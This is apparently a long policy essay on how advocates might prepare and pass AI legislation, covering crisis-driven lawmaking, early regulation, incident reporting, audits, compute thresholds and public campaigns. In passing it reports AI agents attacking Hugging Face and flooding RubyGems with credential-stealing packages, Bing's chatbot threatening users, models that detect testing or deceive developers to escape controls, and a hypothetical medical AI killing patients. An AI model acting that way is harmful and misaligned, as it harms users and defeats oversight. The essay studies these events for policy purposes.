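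The Solarium Commission made two proposals on disclosure, as the Heritage Foundation notes, one on breaches of personal data and the other on incidents at critical infrastructure. Both ideas were circulating before SolarWinds, and FCW (2020), a magazine for federal technology officials, included both in a list of cybersecurity proposals that August. In 2022 Congress enacted the incident reporting proposal but not the breach notification one. The two were similarly prepared, but SolarWinds was mainly an attack on government and corporate networks, so only incident reporting addressed the problem people were worried about. An organisation that prepares a single AI bill is therefore betting both that a crisis will come and that it will be the kind the bill addresses.

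The cases also cannot show how much difference preparation made, because they include no crisis law that Congress wrote from scratch. The Treasury wrote the text of its bill in days, so officials with enough authority may be able to do without a finished draft.

The people who prepared these proposals were also insiders. gabsherm acknowledges this about the three laws it cites, and the education act began with two members of Congress. An outside group needs an official or legislator to adopt its proposal, so gabsherm recommends staying in contact with congressional staff for years and writing proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation but sound enough to survive technical scrutiny. Industry has a large head start, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI by gabsherm's count.

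### Objections to waiting for a wake-up call

Anyone waiting for a shock also has to assume it will come in a useful form. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht criticises advocates for defending politically hopeless proposals by saying that some future event will make them popular, without working out what that event would be or why it would favour them. He compares these advocates to French military planners, who saw the German threat in the 1930s and responded with the Maginot Line. The fortifications suited the previous war, and in 1940 the German army went around them.

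Leicht's first worry is that there may be no moderate disasters. Once AI models can help with serious crimes, developers' safeguards will stop most casual offenders. The people who get past them will be skilled and determined, perhaps running a stolen model, and may do harm in proportion to their effort. The public would then see very little harm before a terrible event. This reasoning assumes that developers keep control of the best models. If freely downloadable models catch up, as Leicht accepts they might, users can remove the safeguards, and smaller harms become more likely again.

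Near-misses are a poor substitute for a public crisis because few people hear about them. Suppose an AI agent orders a dangerous pathogen, and the supplier becomes suspicious and stops the order at the last moment. Specialists will discuss the episode, but it probably won't lead the national news. If AI mostly makes disasters more likely, rather than causing a series of steadily larger ones, the danger can grow for years without affecting how people vote.

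Job losses may also build up gradually. Consulting and software firms might hire slightly fewer graduates each year, freelancers might find a little less work, and new companies might need fewer staff, with no single month bad enough to make headlines. Leicht adds that it would be strange to wait for a wave of displacement large enough to alarm politicians, because early policy is supposed to prevent that harm. His objection applies most strongly to rules meant to slow automation. Unemployment insurance and wage support lose less of their value if politicians act late, because they can still help people who have already lost their jobs.

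Even a major shock may not look like an AI problem at first. After a cyberattack, the public sees failing power grids and ransom demands, and an attack that relied on AI can look like the work of an unusually skilled criminal group. Governments would then tighten cybersecurity without regulating AI models. AI's role in creating a pathogen would be even harder to recognize in time, because diseases spread much faster than evidence of their origin. Leicht points out that serious discussion of whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory began only years after the pandemic had killed millions. By the time investigators establish that AI helped to create a disease, the public may have lost interest.

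This objection is strongest for crimes in which people use AI and have a strong reason to hide that they did. A developer can identify its own systems' involvement much faster. For example, OpenAI linked its agents to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, about a week after the attack.

Leicht expects the first shock to put people from outside AI policy in charge of the debate. A faked video that caused a market panic would bring in specialists on media and elections, and the resulting law might have nothing to do with the most dangerous models. Luck also plays a part. He cites R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a fairly minor technical event after which media attention kept growing on its own. If unemployment rose, politicians would call the unions, employers and labour-policy experts they already know, some of whom regard today's AI policy specialists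 as partly responsible for the problem. Once the parties had chosen their positions and passed a law, a second and more relevant shock would change less.

The first response to a crisis doesn't always settle an issue. Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, a much broader financial reform, less than two years after the bank rescue. In 2001, it granted the powers it had refused in 1996. Later shocks can reopen an issue, but the gaps between these laws ranged from almost two years to more than five, so someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 can't rely on a second attempt.

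Leicht proposes two remedies. The first is to get better at quickly detecting when AI has contributed to a harm, whether an ordinary crime or a catastrophe, so that people learn the cause while they still care. The US has little institutional capacity for this. As gabsherm notes, the government dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, in the middle of an inquiry. CIRCIA's reporting requirements have not taken effect. In November 2026, CISA introduced a more detailed voluntary reporting form. MeriTalk explains that it uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, which makes it easier to connect incidents that seem unrelated. Such a form could easily include questions about the use of AI, although victims often won't know the answers.

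His second remedy is a wider coalition. AI policy groups that worry about catastrophe have neglected unions and the researchers who study AI's present harms, such as discrimination. Any of these groups could become central after the right shock. If they already understood the catastrophic risks and trusted the people warning about them, an opportunity for one group could help the others. But allies want something in return. A union may ask for limits on automation that a group concerned with dangerous capabilities considers irrelevant or harmful, and agreeing on a shared text takes longer than writing one alone. Leicht himself describes deep rifts between these camps. Coalition work, like drafting, therefore has to start well before the shock.

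### An illustrative calculation

These objections can be expressed as a chain of probabilities. The numbers that follow are invented to show how the reasoning works and are not estimates. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a major shock occurs in time to matter. If it does, there is a 50% chance that politicians and the public blame AI. If they do, there is a 30% chance that Congress adopts a particular prepared proposal. The chance of success is then:

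0.60 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.09, or 9%

If an unprepared proposal would have only a 5% chance at the last step, its overall chance is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.05, or 1.5%. Preparation makes success six times as likely, but the prepared proposal still fails 91% of the time, so someone who puts all their effort into this plan should expect to fail. The extra 7.5 percentage points might still be worth a year of work by a few people, because the resulting law could affect a whole country.

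By the same arithmetic, Leicht's two remedies work best alongside drafting proposals. Suppose better investigation raises the chance that people correctly blame AI from 50% to 75%. The prepared proposal's overall chance then rises from 9% to 13.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. The unprepared proposal gains less than one point, because blaming AI achieves little when nobody has a good proposal to offer.

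The chain also needs a step for whether the law takes effect in time, given CIRCIA's slow progress. If the chance of that were 50%, the 9% would fall to 4.5%. However, more than one shock might occur, which would raise the estimate. Two independent opportunities at 9% each would give about a 17% chance that at least one succeeds, but if Leicht is right that the first shock fixes positions, the second opportunity is worth much less than the first.

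The 30% is the hardest number to defend. Basing it on famous crisis laws would make it far too high, because all of those laws passed. It also depends heavily on the proposal. Congress is more likely to adopt a reporting requirement than a tax that would restructure the AI industry, so the proposals most likely to pass may be those that would change the least.

### Whether usable proposals on jobs exist

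Preparing for job losses requires a policy worth preparing. Leicht reviewed the options in *AI & Jobs*, before the burst of bills in 2026, and found none that was politically viable. His test was whether a mainstream politician would be happy to introduce the idea as a bill the next day.

Leicht rejected a universal basic income partly because it replaces wages without replacing the purpose or bargaining power that people get from work. A government that no longer needed its citizens' labour could stop paying them. Most Americans opposed the idea in 2020, and he expected support to fall further once opponents told voters that they would be paying for other people. A newer version, promoted by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would give everyone a share of computing power to use or sell. Leicht saw no large group of voters who wanted computing power in place of a job.

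He preferred policies that steer companies towards AI that assists workers, but developers are focusing on agents that work alone, and a requirement for human approval is easy to attack as red tape. He expected both parties to avoid outright barriers to using AI. Republicans would not want to offend their allies in the technology industry, Democrats would not want to look hostile to technology, and firms in a restricted economy would lose ground to foreign competitors. He feared that politicians would otherwise propose policies they already wanted, such as tariffs, antitrust cases or the limits on automation that dockworkers' unions have sought at American ports.

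The number of proposals grew quickly in 2026. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (June 2026) sorts them by purpose. "Brakes" slow the automation of jobs, "steers" influence the choices of employers and workers, "buffers" reduce the harm to people who lose work, and "shifts" change the role of paid work, for example through a shorter working week or public ownership of some AI wealth. The proposals include wage insurance, more apprenticeships, and tax changes that would stop favouring software over employees. Brookings calls the collection "a soup, not a plan", because the proposals address different problems over very different periods.

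State legislatures have already passed some policies like those Leicht expected politicians to avoid. In 2025 Illinois banned replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals with AI. A 2024 California law requires human judgment in certain sensitive decisions, such as those on health insurance benefits, and a politically varied group of states has since passed versions of it. These laws protect particular professions or the people who depend on them, and concern for patients and consumers often motivated them as much as concern for jobs. They show that a barrier to automation can pass when it is narrow and has a justification besides protecting jobs. Bills pending elsewhere would extend similar protection to truck drivers and media workers.

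CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes bills in Congress also. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would impose a 5% tax on digital advertising revenue, a tax on AI usage and a 50% tax on excess profits. The money would go into a fund that could pay for retraining. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs would tax AI companies on the tokens (small units of text) their models process, at a rate that rises with unemployment, and use the revenue to create jobs. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed longer unemployment benefits when unemployment is high.

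By Leicht's test, these bills make his finding out of date, since several mainstream politicians introduced them. It is unclear whether they could pass, and Brookings does not discuss the politics of its options. All the sponsors CBS News names for the tax and benefit bills are Democrats. The bill with named sponsors from both parties is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI, which applies Leicht's remedy of faster attribution to employment. Reports of layoffs would still miss the jobs that firms never advertise, and employers may misstate the cause. Brookings describes suspicions of "AI washing", in which a company blames AI for cuts it needed to make because it had hired too many people.

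Many of the federal proposals also rely on retraining, which is the easiest policy to agree on but one of the weaker ones. Brookings notes that the United States spends little on training compared with other rich countries, gets a poor return, and has often left trainees with debts and no job. Training helps when employers have vacancies, as they do in nursing and the skilled trades, but it can't create vacancies in occupations where AI does the work.

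Some proposals have reached legislative text, but few are ready for a crisis. Brookings wants governments to work through economic scenarios in advance, as New York City's comptroller has done for the city's finances. New York State has set up a commission of business, labour and policy experts, and Brookings urges other states to do the same after the governors' elections of November 2026. These commissions could ask practical questions that bill summaries leave open, such as how tax collectors would verify a company's token count, or how quickly an agency could enrol half a million people in a new programme. The Treasury had six months to consider buying mortgage assets, but it found out that the auctions would take too long only after Congress had voted the money.

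## The case for and against regulating early

Some advocates want governments to pass binding AI rules before any crisis, rather than only prepare proposals in case one occurs. They argue that some harms from AI would be irreversible, that laws take years to work, that the industry will resist more effectively as it grows, and that short timelines may leave no time to legislate after the first shock. Their opponents reply that nobody can write good rules for a technology that isn't yet understood, and that bad rules are hard to remove.

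### Why waiting could be costly

Legislators usually improve a law by waiting for failures and then correcting them. This doesn't work when the failure is an engineered pandemic, or an AI system that its developers can no longer shut down. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, warns that AI could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm. It acknowledges that some experts think such dangers are decades away, while others think they could arrive within months. It argues that governments can still act on predictions, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. That comparison overstates how reliable AI forecasts are, because physicists could calculate the energy of a nuclear explosion from a well-tested theory, and no such theory predicts what a future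 AI model will do.

The evidence that laws work slowly is stronger. In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which covers private organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Governor Newsom then ordered officials to speed up both. Even so, Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives deadlines of May 2027 for publishing the criteria that verifiers must meet and December 2027 for key work on the register. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, AI companies may have automated their own research before California finishes preparing to check them.

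Bommasani and colleagues support the claim about industry resistance with the history of tobacco. Cigarette companies drowned out independent research on lung cancer when governments were deciding what to do, and weaker federal rules then overrode stronger state ones. They caution that AI companies may not share tobacco companies' motives. AI companies' political behaviour has also been less uniform. Several of the largest developers fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Two years later, several industry leaders endorsed a call to slow development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). So although the industry can fight rules harder as it grows richer, its leaders may also come to want some of them.

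Short timelines make the other arguments for regulating early urgent. If the first serious shock comes a year before transformative AI, a law passed in response that takes three years to work will be too late. Someone who expects transformative AI in the 2040s could accept those arguments and still prefer to wait for better evidence, except on harms that could happen long before then.

### The evidence dilemma

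The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, aims to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin explains it, AI advances quickly while evidence about its risks and how to reduce them emerges slowly. Governments that act on thin evidence may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

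The dilemma isn't an argument for either side, but Bommasani and colleagues argue that there is a reason to act early, because early choices about a technology are hard to change later. Their main example is the internet, which was designed for a small community of users who trusted each other. Researchers were writing about poor computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that was meant to count the machines on the network, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and businesses later built on the same network.

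The report's figures for the resulting damage deserve little weight because they are inconsistent. It puts the annual cost to the United States at "millions of dollars" and, in the next sentence, puts consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. The example also concerns technical conventions more than laws, so it supports designing AI systems securely from the start more clearly than it supports legislating early. If early choices are hard to undo, a badly designed early law will be too.

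### Why early rules could go wrong

Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980) gave the classic account of this problem, the "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harm, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that this knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing form, and its effects become clear only after people use it widely and organise businesses around it.

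Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite Collingridge's dilemma much more often than they engage with the rest of his work. He advised societies to make decisions they can easily correct, keep several technical options open, and avoid relying on a few large installations that are hard to change. For AI law, this advice favours early rules that legislators can easily revise. *Radical Optionality*, which treats transformative AI as a real possibility within ten years, also emphasises keeping options open.

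*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most developed case against early restrictions. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because firms have to build products and reorganise work around it. In a presentation of the same title, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold "over decades". If so, governments have time to learn about AI before they regulate it.

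Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that regulation may "prematurely freeze" products and business models by fixing categories. For example, a law might label all AI in insurance high-risk, whether an insurer uses it to reject claims or to turn scanned forms into text. They say such examples call for flexible regulation rather than none.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a mistake of this kind in the European Union's AI Act. The drafters first wrote the Act for AI systems with a specific purpose, then added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Developers of the most powerful models must report "serious incidents", but the definition of that term dates from the earlier draft. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm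 to property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so a break-in to a company's servers by an AI agent may not count as a serious incident.

The European Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts. OpenAI told EU regulators about the attack on Hugging Face, but it did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference.

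Early rules can also protect large companies from competition. A start-up might pay about as much for a licence or an audit as OpenAI does, with far less revenue to cover it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting who may build or share powerful models would leave many products relying on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of those products. Legislators can reduce the burden by exempting small firms. SB 53, the law that California passed in 2025 after the veto of SB 1047, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

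An unpopular early proposal might also discredit later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that SB 1047 united companies protecting their interests with scholars who thought the government was exceeding its authority on the basis of unproven fears. The damage didn't last in California, at least, which passed SB 53 a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In September 2026, he asked officials how to introduce several of the provisions he had rejected.

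*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, warns that restrictions can be mistaken even when the fear behind them is reasonable. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself access to all encrypted messages, fearing that encryption would help criminals hide. Courts and later administrations reversed these policies, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Permanent restrictions could have done great economic harm. But because the government did reverse course, the example doesn't show that early errors always last.

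### What resilience would require

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience than restrict AI models. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders, for instance, or pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids. These defences work whether or not an attacker used AI. They also keep working after a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that to happen within months, because freely downloadable models are close behind the best private ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also read the history of the internet differently from Bommasani and colleagues, crediting its survival to better software and prompt repairs. They accept that government action might have reduced the damage along the way.

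Their optimism about timing does not extend to every danger. A company may need years to reorganise around AI, but an attacker doesn't, so harm could come early even if economic change is slow. Some of their proposals also depend on their predictions about AI being right. For example, they favour releasing models openly to increase competition, but concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

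Resilience also needs legislation and public money. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States is bad at such ordinary policymaking, and that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on transparency and audits, which people on both sides support. They expect that governments that neglect resilience will be forced into harsher and less effective measures. This is an argument for acting early, though mainly on public defences and information. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, adds that their argument does not apply to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

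A simple calculation locates the remaining disagreement. Let *p* be the probability that transformative AI arrives before a law written after the first shock could take effect. Suppose that an early law brings a benefit *B* in that case and otherwise only a cost *C*. Passing it early is worthwhile if:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *B*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

At a probability of 50%, the benefit only has to exceed the cost. At 20% it has to be more than four times the cost, and at 10% more than nine times.

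Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like this because *p* is little more than a personal judgment. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, but AI catastrophes have no comparable record and no precise model. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. But using the formula leads to the same policies, because a rule with almost no downside is worth having at almost any value of *p*. People who disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive can therefore agree on a rule if it would do little harm should it prove mistaken.

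### Three kinds of rule

Disclosure, audits and compute thresholds are the most common proposals for regulating frontier AI, and a mistake would do much more harm with some than with others.

| Rule | Cost of an early mistake | Ease of amendment | Value if transformative AI arrives in two years | Value if it arrives in fifteen years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Usually low | Fairly easy, unless many states copy the same text | High if it covers unreleased models | High, because the record of incidents grows |
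| Mandatory outside audits | Moderate, including false reassurance | Harder once firms and auditors have invested in a standard | Low, unless existing evaluators get access quickly | High, because auditors have time to improve |
| Training-compute thresholds | Depends on the duty attached | Easy if an agency can change the number | High | Low if the number stays fixed |

Incident reporting laws have already been tested. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define them identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and one of those requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only when this "demonstrates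 materially increased catastrophic risk". In August 2026, a California emergency official told a hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

The drafting error did little harm that time because OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, but another company might not. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the definition is circular, because a developer has to know how dangerous an incident was before it must report anything, although reporting is meant to establish that. When a report is due, SB 53 requires little more than the date and a short description.

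LawAI proposes that California list events that developers can observe, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and require developers to report them whether or not harm follows. The proposal would also let the state's emergency office add categories without new legislation. Under SB 53, the state's technology department must recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025), but the legislature has to pass them. The other two states adopted the same definition, so three legislatures would have to act to correct it everywhere.

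If transformative AI arrives soon, reporting rules are most valuable if they cover the models that companies use internally. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first to use their own best models, often with fewer safeguards, so a government that sees only public releases could miss the automation of AI research entirely. A badly designed reporting requirement can still reduce what officials learn. California requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, but LawAI notes that a company can reveal less by assessing less. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting and transparency however AI develops, which makes these the easiest early rules to defend.

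Audits are harder to introduce early because few qualified auditors exist. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual audits but delayed them so that a "nascent industry of AI auditors" could grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The final law dropped the audit requirement. Waiting for the industry to mature is also a problem, because few firms will train auditors before companies are required to hire them.

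The tests are also weak. Bommasani and colleagues say that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science and that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a test may understate the danger. A certificate based on such tests could make officials less careful. Companies that have paid to meet a standard, and auditors who earn their living from it, would have reasons to defend it.

Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless support outside assessment. Energy companies documented the risks of climate change internally, and independent checks could have given governments better information. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that capable evaluators can already do useful work, but METR depended on the company's cooperation and could not publish all its evidence. If transformative AI is two years away, giving a few existing evaluators a legal right of access would therefore help more than licensing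 a new profession. Licensing makes more sense if there are fifteen years to prepare.

A compute threshold decides which developers or models a rule covers, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's since-rescinded executive order used the same figure for reporting, as Lawfare described. A badly chosen threshold does little harm when the rule requires a report, but much more when it requires a licence or imposes a ban.

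Any fixed number becomes outdated because developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose that a capability first requires *C*₀ FLOP and that efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year. The compute required falls below a threshold *T* after *t* years, where:

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*T*) / ln *g*

If a dangerous capability first appears at 10²⁷ FLOP and efficiency triples every year, models with that capability will fall below a 10²⁶ FLOP training threshold after about 2.1 years. These inputs are illustrative, but the problem may already exist. LawAI says public data are not enough to determine whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack exceeded the threshold. Developers can also improve results by using more computing power when a model answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. As computing gets cheaper, more harmless models will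 also exceed the threshold.

Over two years these errors are tolerable, because the largest training runs will probably still produce most of the best models. Over fifteen years a fixed threshold could miss dangerous models while burdening ordinary ones. SB 53 requires an annual review of its definition of "frontier model", according to the law firm ZwillGen. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to change what the threshold measures as well as its value. LawAI proposes that any frontier developer report incidents involving all its foundation models, including small and unreleased ones. The threshold would then identify companies, and a covered company's efficient new model would be subject to reporting even if it fell below the threshold.

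### Early laws as a base for crisis laws

Supporters of early regulation reply that even if the first rules are wrong or weak, legislators can fix them in a crisis. Amending a definition takes less time than designing a system of regulation, and with a law in place, some agency is already responsible for the subject. On this view, SB 53 might be valuable mainly as the basis for a later version of the law.

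California provides the best evidence so far. SB 53 was less than a year old when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Because the state already had a reporting rule, officials could explain at the August hearing exactly why the attack fell outside it. On September 18, Newsom ordered officials to recommend changes to state law within two months. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the changes under consideration. Two would build on existing duties by requiring independent verification of the safety documents that companies already have to file and by widening the definition of reportable incidents. The others, auditors based inside AI laboratories and a kill switch, revive ideas from SB 1047, which was vetoed. About as much of the agenda therefore came from the vetoed bill as from the enacted one, which supports preparing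 proposals as well as passing early laws.

In November, Governor Newsom of California announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). His order could only ask for recommendations, so the legislature would still have to pass any new duties for companies. Newsom is also a likely presidential candidate who had signed the original law, SB 53, and the attacks had alarmed the public. A governor less interested in AI might have cited that law as proof that the state had already acted.

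Older crisis laws also often built on existing ones. Much of the PATRIOT Act amended earlier statutes, including the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which helps explain how Congress passed it so quickly. Congress also had an existing programme to repair in Trade Adjustment Assistance, but it took twelve years to do so, which would be far too slow if transformative AI arrives soon. Biden's compute threshold provided no lasting base, because a later president could cancel it without Congress. Legislators who add to an early text may also keep its mistakes, as the EU's definition of serious incidents illustrates.

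State laws may also influence a federal one. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that proposals in Congress include mandatory incident reporting, transparency rules, continuous independent evaluation and a kill switch, all of which California has enacted or considered. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for mandatory audits, told AP that state laws are increasing the pressure on Congress. Lawmakers have not agreed on which ideas to adopt or on whether a federal law should override the states. SB 53 addresses part of this problem by letting the state's emergency office recognise federal reporting rules that are substantially equivalent or stricter, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. But Congress could still replace California's law with a weaker one, as happened with tobacco.

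## Whether advocates should raise public attention to AI or keep it low

Advocates who draft proposals or seek early laws must also decide how much they want the public to care about AI. Most voters already tell pollsters they favour regulating it, so the dispute is mainly about how much attention the issue should get. Some campaigners want to make AI a leading political issue as soon as possible, because politicians otherwise have little reason to confront a rich industry. Leicht thinks publicity often makes good policy less likely, and that specialists should settle the most delicate questions before voters notice them.

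### The case for public pressure now

Campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that persuasion is slow and has to begin long before any crisis. They criticise allies who hope a small disaster will win the public over without much effort. In their view, an event changes people's minds only if they already have some idea of what it means, and spreading that idea takes a lot of petitioning, organising and awkward conversation.

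The campaigners imagine an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment, concludes that patients' deaths would reduce costs and suffering, and kills several thousand people. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, so at first few people connect the deaths with AI. Leicht worries about the same confusion in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, but he proposes faster investigation, whereas the campaigners want the public to understand the risk beforehand.

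Near misses are even easier to dismiss. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened several users. It had no means of carrying out the threats, so many people found them funny. The same near miss can convince one person that the danger is serious and another that nothing bad ever happens. The campaigners therefore want to teach a general view of AI risk instead of a single scenario, since nobody knows which one will occur.

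Others agree about the groundwork but argue that, if opportunities are rare, advocates should protect their credibility and save claims that sound extreme today for a crisis, when they would sound sensible. Another reply is that accidents mainly help engineers, who can study a real failure in detail, as air-crash investigators do. But those investigators have legal powers, and the public already insists on safe aircraft. Neither is true of AI yet, so this reply depends on political support that the campaigners are still trying to create.

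European opposition to genetically modified food is a useful precedent. Activists had been organising since the 1980s and were ready to use several events that drew attention to food and biotechnology between 1996 and 1998, including the "mad cow" crisis, the arrival of modified American soya and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. None of these events showed that modified food had hurt anyone, but supermarkets began removing modified ingredients, and the European Union paused approvals of new modified crops from 1998 to 2004. The American civil rights movement also used a trigger that was not a disaster. Local activists had already discussed boycotting the buses in Montgomery, Alabama, when police arrested Rosa Parks in 1955.

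These cases support organising early, but they were successes, so they don't show how often organised movements fail. Shoppers also gave up almost nothing by refusing modified food, while many people use AI every day and employers want the savings. The food campaign is also mixed evidence for the value of public pressure. Scientific reviews have found no evidence that the approved crops are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones, so public pressure produced a strong policy against what was probably a small risk.

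### Campaigning on everyday harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) agree that advocates need public pressure but think extinction is the wrong subject for a campaign. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they are applying findings from other fields and have no direct experiments on AI.

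Trippenbach and colleagues draw partly on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. But 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. The researchers conclude that people see AI as one of several forces making their lives less secure, so campaigners can reach them through worries they already have.

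The researchers also looked for people who might act on those worries. They used a statistical model to sort respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions, then picked out five groups that were more worried about AI and more inclined towards civic action. They describe two in detail. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily, mostly hold mid-level white-collar jobs, and fear for those jobs. "World Guardians" are older and more affluent, and worry more about society than about their own work. The two groups represent about 51 million people across the five countries.

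In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. A message's score rose when people picked it as the most compelling and fell when they picked it as the least. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, followed by inequality and mental health. Existential risk scored lowest overall. The paper's abstract says it came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

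This test measured stated preferences, not actions such as signing a petition or calling a legislator. Because respondents always had to choose between messages, it would have produced a winner even if none of the messages moved anyone. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. A single message about an AI therapist accounted for most of the poor score for mental health, and unlucky wording could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way.

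A bigger problem for a campaign about jobs is that people in the focus groups cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. This fits Hall's view that anxious workers have not yet begun to make organised demands. A more discouraging result comes from *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, an experiment in several countries that tested competing political narratives about AI's economic effects. The narratives changed policy preferences in the expected directions but reduced engagement in political mobilisation. A campaign about AI and jobs might therefore win people's agreement but leave fewer of them willing to act.

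A successful campaign on everyday harms might do little about catastrophic ones. Trippenbach and colleagues hope it would help with those too, and give the example of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Outrage at these deaths could lead to testing before release, outside audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help with more dangerous systems. But they admit that governments might stop at age limits or parental controls. Getting the broader rules would depend on someone having drafted them and arguing for them at the time.

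### Leicht's case for settling some issues quietly

Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* (spring 2026) that popular attention makes AI policy unpredictable. AI affects people through long chains of products and employers, so voters can't easily tell what it has caused. Once they worry about AI and jobs, they will blame it for unemployment whatever its cause. They will also notice a closed office more readily than slightly faster growth. Politicians will fit AI into the arguments they already make. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders treats it as a case of corporate power, and the Republican Josh Hawley treats it as another reason to distrust big technology companies. Support for an AI law then depends more on the economy and on party grievances than on how well the law would work.

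He therefore divides policies into two kinds. Policies of the first kind need precision, because a slightly wrong version could do more harm than good. For him, these include international treaties and rules on frontier models, and he wants companies, specialists and legislators to agree on them out of public view. He fears that clumsy rules would push companies to use their best models only internally, where democratic governments have less influence.

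Other policies will attract public attention whatever advocates do, or need it to pass. His main example is large-scale redistribution after job losses. For such policies, he recommends suggesting ideas early, when doing so takes little effort. Some politicians are likely to campaign on jobs, and advocates could persuade them that a general rise in corporate income tax would be as popular as a tax on AI tokens, and much better policy. He hoped to prevent proposals like the token tax from Representatives Casar, Foushee and Jacobs. He also suggests that AI companies could prepare to support generous but temporary welfare payments instead of denying that workers will lose jobs.

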